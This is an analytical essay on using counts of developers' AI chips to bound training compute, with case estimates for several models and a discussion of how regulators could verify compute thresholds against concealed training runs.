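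*Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests around 3×10^26 FLOP "or a bit more" for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This agrees with the lower estimates for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. But the commentary also discusses what a training system with 100,000 H100s should be able to produce, so its figure may rest on much the same reasoning. Estimates that multiply the same cluster size by the same duration will agree even if only half the chips were in use.

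Epoch AI estimates xAI's fleet from the chips at Colossus and Grok 3's compute from the same site, so these two estimates also share a source. If Colossus had held a fifth fewer chips than xAI claimed, both estimates would fall and the factor would hardly change, so the factor can be stable and still be wrong. OpenAI's case is a little better, because the fleet estimate comes from the company's power disclosures and the cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a site in Arizona.

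The figures for closed models are estimates, which Epoch AI labels "confident" if it expects them to be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. If Grok 3 used only a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, xAI's factor would be about 41 instead of 14, still far below Meta's. The factor couldn't be three times lower, because Grok 3 would have needed three times the estimated 4.64×10^26 FLOP, which is more than 100,000 H100s could have done in 90 days, even at their full 16-bit speed.

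When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI infers training compute from the model's benchmark scores instead of from chips or tokens. This avoids circularity because the estimate doesn't depend on a chip count. However, better data or training methods also raise scores, so the method overstates how much compute a very efficient developer used.

Multiplying parameters by tokens is the best way to avoid circular reasoning. Neither number depends on the chips, so the result could disagree with the hardware evidence, and agreement therefore supports the estimate. The two agree for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus also have published parameter and token counts.

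### DeepSeek-V3 and the disputed fleet

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is well established, though the size of DeepSeek's fleet is not. The company's technical report of December 2024 gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Applying the rule of thumb to the parameters and tokens gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. At the H800's 16-bit peak, which equals the H100's, the reported chip-hours could have supplied 9.9×10^24 FLOP, so utilisation was 33%, or about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Both are ordinary values, so the reported chip-hours are enough to account for the model's training compute. The check can't rule out that DeepSeek used more chip-hours than it reported, since a less efficient run would have needed more of them for the same arithmetic.

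DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, whose engineers have described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Together with the 2,048 H800s, that makes a documented fleet of about 5,200 H100e. But Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US export rules barred it from buying. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 Hopper chips, but thought they were a mix of about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Nvidia made the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput.

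| Fleet assumed for DeepSeek | H100e | Fleet ÷ chips in the run | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2,048 H800s in the run | 2,048 | 1.0 | 19 |
| Those and 10,000 A100s | about 5,200 | 2.5 | 49 |
| SemiAnalysis's mixture | about 24,500 | 12 | 230 |
| 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 24 | 475 |

The factor varies 25-fold across the rows, even though the run is the same in each. The last two rows both assume 50,000 Hopper chips, and their factors differ only because the H20s are slower.

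A company with a large fleet could have trained V3 as cheaply as the report implied, although much of the public argument was about whether this was possible. The chip-hours describe one final run, and DeepSeek said that they left out earlier research and experiments. Even with 50,000 H100s, its chip ratio would have been 24, the same as Meta's for Llama 3.1. We therefore can't infer from a large fleet that DeepSeek understated the run, or from a small run that its fleet was small.

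Sales records are unlikely to give a reliable ceiling on DeepSeek's compute. Epoch AI estimates Chinese customers' chips as a group and leaves out smuggled ones. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. A ceiling based on documented chips could therefore be too low.

### Apertus: a fleet of known size

Apertus avoids the uncertainty about the fleet because it was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer belonging to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) lists 10,752 GH200s in the machine's main partition. Each GH200 combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU that has the same nominal 16-bit peak as the H100. The factor here leaves out some older and different accelerators that are also part of Alps.

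*Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, also gives the training compute, 6.74×10^24 FLOP for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The simple rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6.3×10^24, 7% less. The run took roughly three months on up to 4,096 chips, so the factor of 50 between the bound and the run's compute is the product of 2.6 for chips, 4.1 for time and 4.7 for utilisation.

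The last of these terms may be too high. A run of 90 days on 4,096 chips would take 8.8 million chip-hours, but *Apertus* reports only about 6 million, which it describes as an undercount because failures, downtime and some other overheads are left out. The run may not have used all 4,096 chips throughout. On the reported chip-hours alone, utilisation was 32% rather than 21%. The product of the three terms stays at 50 either way, because the total compute, the fleet and the year are fixed.

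*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version, also provides an independent check on the figure of 6 million chip-hours. It gives a speed of roughly 750 tokens a second per chip and says this matches the earlier 70-billion-parameter run. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.6 million chip-hours. Few other runs let outsiders check the chips, the hours and the arithmetic against each other this closely.

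The figures for the new version also show how far a quoted speed can exceed a run's average speed. In one phase of training on 512 nodes of four chips each, the sustained speed was 713 tokens a second per chip. But the phase processed 400 billion tokens in 158 hours, which averages only about 340 tokens a second per chip if all 2,048 chips were assigned throughout. On that assumption, utilisation was about 16% over the whole phase, compared with 33% at the quoted speed. The same calculation also gives 16% for a second, longer phase.

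Even the ceiling for Alps is higher than the machine could reach, because the operators limit each GH200 to 660 watts, and *Apertus 1.5* reports that the chips can't attain their nominal peak under that limit. The bound still holds, but part of the gap is computation that the chips couldn't have done under any schedule.

Scheduling changed the chip term. Alps is a public centre that serves climate research, weather forecasting and other sciences, and its staff can reassign nodes between groups of users. Coles and colleagues report that they temporarily gave Apertus more nodes to help it meet its release deadline. The ratio of 2.6 therefore depended partly on how they chose to allocate nodes.

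### Which runs are missing?

The table leaves out Google and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, because neither publishes the parameter or training token counts of its leading models. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took 3×10^26 FLOP, the LessWrong commentary's figure, then the bound based on the 1.36 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2024 is about 140 times the run's compute. Counting only the 420,000 H100e available to Google DeepMind lowers the factor to 44. Epoch AI guesses that the run used 8,000 to 83,000 H100e, which would make Google's whole fleet between 16 and 170 times as large as the run's share. These estimates are too uncertain to list alongside the one for Llama 3.1, but they suggest that Google is more like Meta than like xAI, as one would expect of a company with large advertising and cloud businesses.

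The models with good figures are not a random selection. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but calculating a factor also requires an estimate of the developer's fleet around the time of the run, and Epoch AI's estimates of available chips cover only five developers. Parameter and token counts are mostly public for models whose weights are public, so the selection favours Meta, Chinese developers and research institutes over the companies with the largest runs. All the factors below 40 in the table belong to closed models, and none of them has an independent numerator. The sample can't show whether closed developers generally concentrate their chips more, because it includes only two of them: xAI, which had a new cluster, and OpenAI, whose run size is uncertain severalfold.

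The factor also depends on comparing the bound with a developer's largest known run rather than a smaller one. *UberWeb* gives 7.2×10^23 FLOP for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and the bound from Meta's mid-2024 fleet is about 17,000 times that figure. A larger, undisclosed run would have a lower factor than the one in the table. If Meta had trained an undisclosed model on all 100,000 chips of its largest cluster for 90 days at 40% utilisation, that run would have used 3.1×10^26 FLOP, and the bound for the end of 2024 would be about 84 times its compute rather than 500.

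## What can a fleet-based bound prove or rule out?

A checker who knows how many chips a developer has can show that a run above a certain size was impossible, but can't show that a smaller run didn't happen. This can clear a small developer of crossing a legal threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, but it can't clear a large developer. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI could have done a run of that size in 90 days with under 2% of its chips.

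### A ceiling but no floor

A count of a developer's chips can expose an overstated claim about a training run's compute, but not an understated one. Suppose a start-up with 2,048 H100s tells investors that it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Even at peak 8-bit speed, the chips could have done only 3.2×10^25 FLOP in that time, so the claim is false unless the start-up also used chips that the checker doesn't know about.

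To refute a developer's compute claim safely, a checker has to resolve every uncertainty in the developer's favor. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this means using the top of the estimated range for its fleet (2.41 million H100e) and assuming the chips run at their 8-bit peak with no lost time. The ceiling is then 3.7×10^28 FLOP in 90 days, over 70 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so only a wildly exaggerated claim would exceed it.

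Suppose a developer reports 9×10^25 FLOP for a run that actually took 3×10^26. Both figures are far below the most compute a large fleet could supply. The chips may have spent the rest of their time serving users, running experiments or standing idle, so the number of chips can't establish a minimum for the compute used in any run.

Laws and treaties mostly have to guard against developers understating the compute of a training run, because their requirements apply only above a threshold. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, applies above 10^26 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.

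A developer can also underreport its compute without lying. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear counting rules create loopholes in laws with compute thresholds. If the rules don't mention reinforcement learning, for example, a developer could report 8×10^25 FLOP of pre-training and leave out the 4×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning that followed. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study developers that split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. Neither practice lowers the fleet-based bound, because it covers all the computation the chips could have done.

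### How small must a fleet be?

At 40% of the 16-bit peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs

10^26 ÷ (9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78×10^6) ≈ 32,500 H100s,

or about 70 million chip-hours. A developer with fewer chips could not have done the run under these conditions. But 90 days and 40% describe an ordinary run, not the limits of what is possible. The table gives the fleet needed under other assumptions.

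| Speed of the chips | H100s needed in 90 days | H100s needed in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 32,500 | 8,000 |
| 40% of 8-bit peak | 16,200 | 4,000 |
| Full 8-bit peak | 6,500 | 1,600 |

A fleet of fewer than 1,600 H100s would stay safely below the threshold in any run of up to a year. Between 1,600 and 32,500, whether a fleet could reach the threshold depends on the assumptions. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer with 10,752 GH200s, could do 3.3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, but 1.3×10^26 in a year. For DeepSeek, it depends on whose fleet estimate is right. The documented 5,200 H100e are too few for a threshold-sized run in 90 days on any row of the table, while 50,000 H100s would be enough on every row.

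A count of owned chips clears a developer only if the checker can also rule out large rentals, for instance from cloud companies' records. A company that owns no chips could rent 32,500 H100s for 90 days for about $140 million, at $2 per chip-hour.

### Past ratios are not a safe discount

Dividing the bound by the overstatement factors of known runs doesn't reliably tighten it, because those factors range from about 14 to 500. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had a one-year peak of 5.4×10^28 FLOP at 16 bits. Dividing that by Grok 3's lowest factor, 14, gives 3.9×10^27 FLOP for the largest run. The factor for GPT-4.5 gives 2.3×10^27, and the one for Meta's Behemoth gives 1.1×10^26, barely above the threshold.

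These factors reflect how companies chose to use their chips, and any developer can choose differently next year. They also come from runs that outsiders know about, so they exclude the hidden runs a checker would be looking for.

Even the most cautious of these discounts fails. Suppose a regulator clears every developer whose one-year bound is less than 14 times the threshold, or 1.4×10^27 FLOP. A company with 44,900 H100s would just pass, but a 90-day run on all of them at 40% utilisation would use 1.4×10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold. When a run uses every chip, the bound overstates its compute only because the run is shorter than a year and utilisation is below 100%. Together these account for a factor of about 10, so any discount above 10 is unsafe for such a run. A longer run would lower the safe discount further.

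### What could a developer do if it tried?

The full-reallocation bound is the compute of one run if a developer moved every operating chip it controls to that run. For OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e over 90 days at 40% utilisation, it is

1.74×10^6 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78×10^6 ≈ 5.4×10^27 FLOP.

That is 54 times the legal threshold and about 20 times the estimate for GPT-4.5.

A run on a single site would be smaller. If OpenAI's largest site had the 470,000 H100e estimated for Anthropic's Indiana campus, it could do about 1.4×10^27 FLOP in the same time, which is still 14 times the threshold. The single-site limit is less firm than the chip count because developers can link their data centres.

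A company would be very unlikely to put its whole fleet on one training run, because it would have to stop serving users. At OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion a year, 90 days without service would cost it roughly $3.2 billion, and some customers would not come back. Hundreds of millions of people would also notice the outage.

Assuming that a developer keeps serving its users does little to tighten the bound. A rough extrapolation for 2025 puts serving at 39% of OpenAI's compute. If that is right, the company could keep all its users and still put the other 61% into one run, which would reach 3.3×10^27 FLOP. This lowers the bound by a factor of only 1.6, and outsiders couldn't see that the company had canceled experiments to free up the chips. A threshold-sized run would need far less, about 3% of the chips that don't serve users.

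Employees might report a hidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, any of whom could become a whistleblower. They caution that whistleblowing depends on the employees' loyalty and on how well the employer keeps teams apart. A run on 2% of the fleet might not look unusual to the people working on it, especially if they don't know what the company has told the regulator.

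Lost revenue is also a weaker deterrent if the developer is a government project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), assumes that the cheater is a state with ample resources. Such a state might be willing to give up a few months of chatbot service for a military advantage.

### Counting sites, hours and power

Inspectors can improve on outside estimates of a fleet by counting its chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors do this at data centres and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. This requires physical access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer can spread a run over many sites.

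Spreading a training run across sites also makes it risky to ignore small ones. A site with 5,000 H100s could do only 1.5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, but seven such sites together could pass 10^26 FLOP.

As a physical remedy, Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but an outside connection that can carry only the text of requests and answers. The chips could serve users normally but couldn't exchange gradients with other groups fast enough to train together efficiently. At 40% utilisation, one such group could do about 4×10^23 FLOP in 90 days, or 1/250 of the threshold. A checker could then safely subtract these chips from the bound for pre-training, because moving them to a large run would require new cables, not just a management decision. Reinforcement learning is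 a possible gap because it needs less bandwidth, though a slow enough connection would still delay the parameter updates.

Dated logs tighten the other terms. If a log lists which chips did which job and when, the checker no longer has to assume that the whole fleet worked on one run for a year. But the developer writes the log, so the checker needs a way to test it.

Power records are harder to fake and can show whether chips were running. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data centre's power use, and meters at each server would be enough to count chip-hours. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

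Electricity use is a poor guide to FLOP, however. In principle, the checker multiplies the power at each moment by the number of operations the chip does per unit of energy, then adds up the results. But that number depends on the type of work, clock speed, cooling and how much data the chip moves. Baker and colleagues cite utilisation figures from below 1% to around 90%. They also note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. On a fleet the size of OpenAI's, a 2% difference over 90 days is about 10^26 FLOP.

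### Subtracting what the developer can explain

Compute accounting combines these records. The checker works out the total chip-hours available, subtracts those that went to declared and verified work, and asks whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours.

The invented company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run at the threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million of them. If the checker confirms the chips in crates, the rentals, the serving and the declared training run, but can't examine any of the experiments, 32 million chip-hours (15% of the total) remain unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for only 4.7×10^25 FLOP, so a separate run of 10^26 FLOP is impossible.

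The company could still have added those chip-hours to its declared run of 6.2×10^25 FLOP, which would bring that run to 1.09×10^26 FLOP. The checker therefore also has to confirm how the company produced the declared model, or verify about a fifth of the experiments.

A developer could hide a training run by overstating how much harmless work its chips did. Baker and colleagues propose re-running random segments of the declared work on secured computers to see whether the results match. A determined developer might forge results it never computed, so they also recommend tests for forged data and code. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

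Even if the declared work is genuine, the checker has to decide how many chip-hours it should have taken. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

**The checker can assume efficient work**, dividing the declared FLOP by what a well-run chip could do in an hour to estimate the chip-hours needed. The assumed utilisation has to be high, because otherwise a developer with better software could finish the declared work early and use the spare hours for something else. But a high assumption makes honest developers look suspicious. If the checker assumed 50% utilisation, the 3.3×10^24 FLOP of pre-training for Reflection's Beam would account for only about 0.8 million of the 3.2 million chip-hours it took. The rest went on stoppages and slow arithmetic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker use a realistic best case and help developers reach it.

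Estimating operations from power avoids the guess about utilisation, but recomputing intermediate results can make the actual number of operations a third higher than the declared number. A run honestly declared at 10^27 FLOP could therefore involve 1.33×10^27. The difference is more than three threshold-sized runs, and a developer could use it to train something else while claiming to be recomputing. A rule could limit the ratio of actual to declared operations, but a ban on recomputation would make training substantially less efficient.

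Power readings are also ambiguous. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B with the same power, while for another server the numbers are reversed. The developer runs the faster job on each server, for a total of 400 operations. It then claims that each server ran its slower job, which would account for only 200. To prevent this, the checker can insist on explanations in which each server runs the job it does faster.

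The checker counts a chip-hour as explained only if measurements such as the chip's changing power draw fit the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a GPU's supply current for 23.4 hours, using a coil that works without the operator's cooperation. A statistical model fitted only to idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded intervals of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

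That is a strong result for a small test, but several obstacles remain to using the monitor on a fleet. Kimpson found that it can miss hidden training without warning if the operator trains a model while the checker records the supposedly permitted work. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a million monitored chips would produce over 100,000 false alarms an hour. Because the monitor accepts inference as permitted, it would presumably also accept most of the chips in a reinforcement-learning run.

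Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but say that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or tested against cheating. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), still describes the technical tools as not ready to deploy. David is not an expert, but nothing in Kimpson's small test contradicts that assessment.

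### What a 6% error leaves room for

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) relies more on company records and less on sensors. It proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks. A company would first log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, dates and user. The log would also identify the code and data for research jobs, and the model and number of tokens for inference. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. In an example of the published result, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle.

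An outside auditor would check the disclosure, which would also describe the audit method, any unresolved discrepancies and the estimated error. The company would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be picked. This sampling would work well against one large disguised run. If such projects took 4% of an OpenAI-sized fleet, as in the example, a threshold-sized run hidden among them would use nearly half of the category's compute and almost certainly be picked. This check wouldn't catch a run disguised as customer service.

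Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements have consequences, first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. They concede that the basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not the result of an audit. In a copy of the text on the AI Futures Project blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

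Even if the 6% error figure is right, an error of that size would be too large for enforcing a threshold on the largest fleets. The table assumes that the error is a share of all the developer's compute and that the hidden run lasts 90 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak.

| Fleet (H100e) | 6% of the fleet | Hidden run that would fit (FLOP) | Error that would hide 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (1.74 million) | 104,000 | 3.2×10^26 | 1.9% |
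| Anthropic, end of 2025 (1.19 million) | 71,000 | 2.2×10^26 | 2.7% |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 (635,000) | 38,000 | 1.2×10^26 | 5.1% |
| Invented example (100,000) | 6,000 | 1.8×10^25 | 33% |

At OpenAI, an audit error of 6% could hide a training run larger than the estimate for GPT-4.5. That share of its chips could reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in four weeks, or two reporting periods. An audit this accurate could rule out a run of that size only for fleets below about 540,000 H100e. Larger fleets need more accurate audits. If OpenAI had three times as many chips, the auditor would need to account for more than 99.3% of the chips' time.

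The error matters less for the aim of Larsen and Dean's proposal, which is to limit capabilities research to a share of compute such as 15%. A true share of 21% would still be about a third of the 64% in their example. An audit can be accurate enough to show that a company has changed its priorities and still miss an entire training run.

Shares also mean little if the total is wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors have to verify the inventory of chips as well as their use, because a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. An outside fleet estimate can provide only a rough check on that inventory. The 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet, based on its power disclosures, runs from 1.24 to 2.17 million H100e. Chips equal to the difference could complete 28 threshold-sized runs in 90 days.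 An outsider might notice if OpenAI left half its chips off the inventory, but not if it left off 2%.

### Where a chip count is enough

Despite these limits, a rough bound is often the best place to start. It needs little cooperation from the developer, and false logs can't lower it, so a cheater has to hide the chips themselves. For the many companies and universities with a few hundred chips and no large rental contracts, it rules out a training run above a 10^26 threshold with almost no effort. Inspectors can then concentrate on the few developers with huge fleets. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to verify only developers above a certain level, such as hundreds of thousands of chips.

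Some rules need only a chip count. If a treaty limited the computing power that each party could own, Baker and colleagues note, inspectors would only have to check the declared inventory and look for hidden clusters. They wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. But such a limit would also restrict harmless uses. A cap of 6,500 H100e would rule out a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, even at full 8-bit speed, but it would also rule out serving a popular model to the public.

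The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a chip count to bound what small owners can train, by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty bans training, so inspectors could largely ignore a single group of that size. But the same chips would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and 21 such groups training together over the internet could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if their slow connections didn't reduce their speed.
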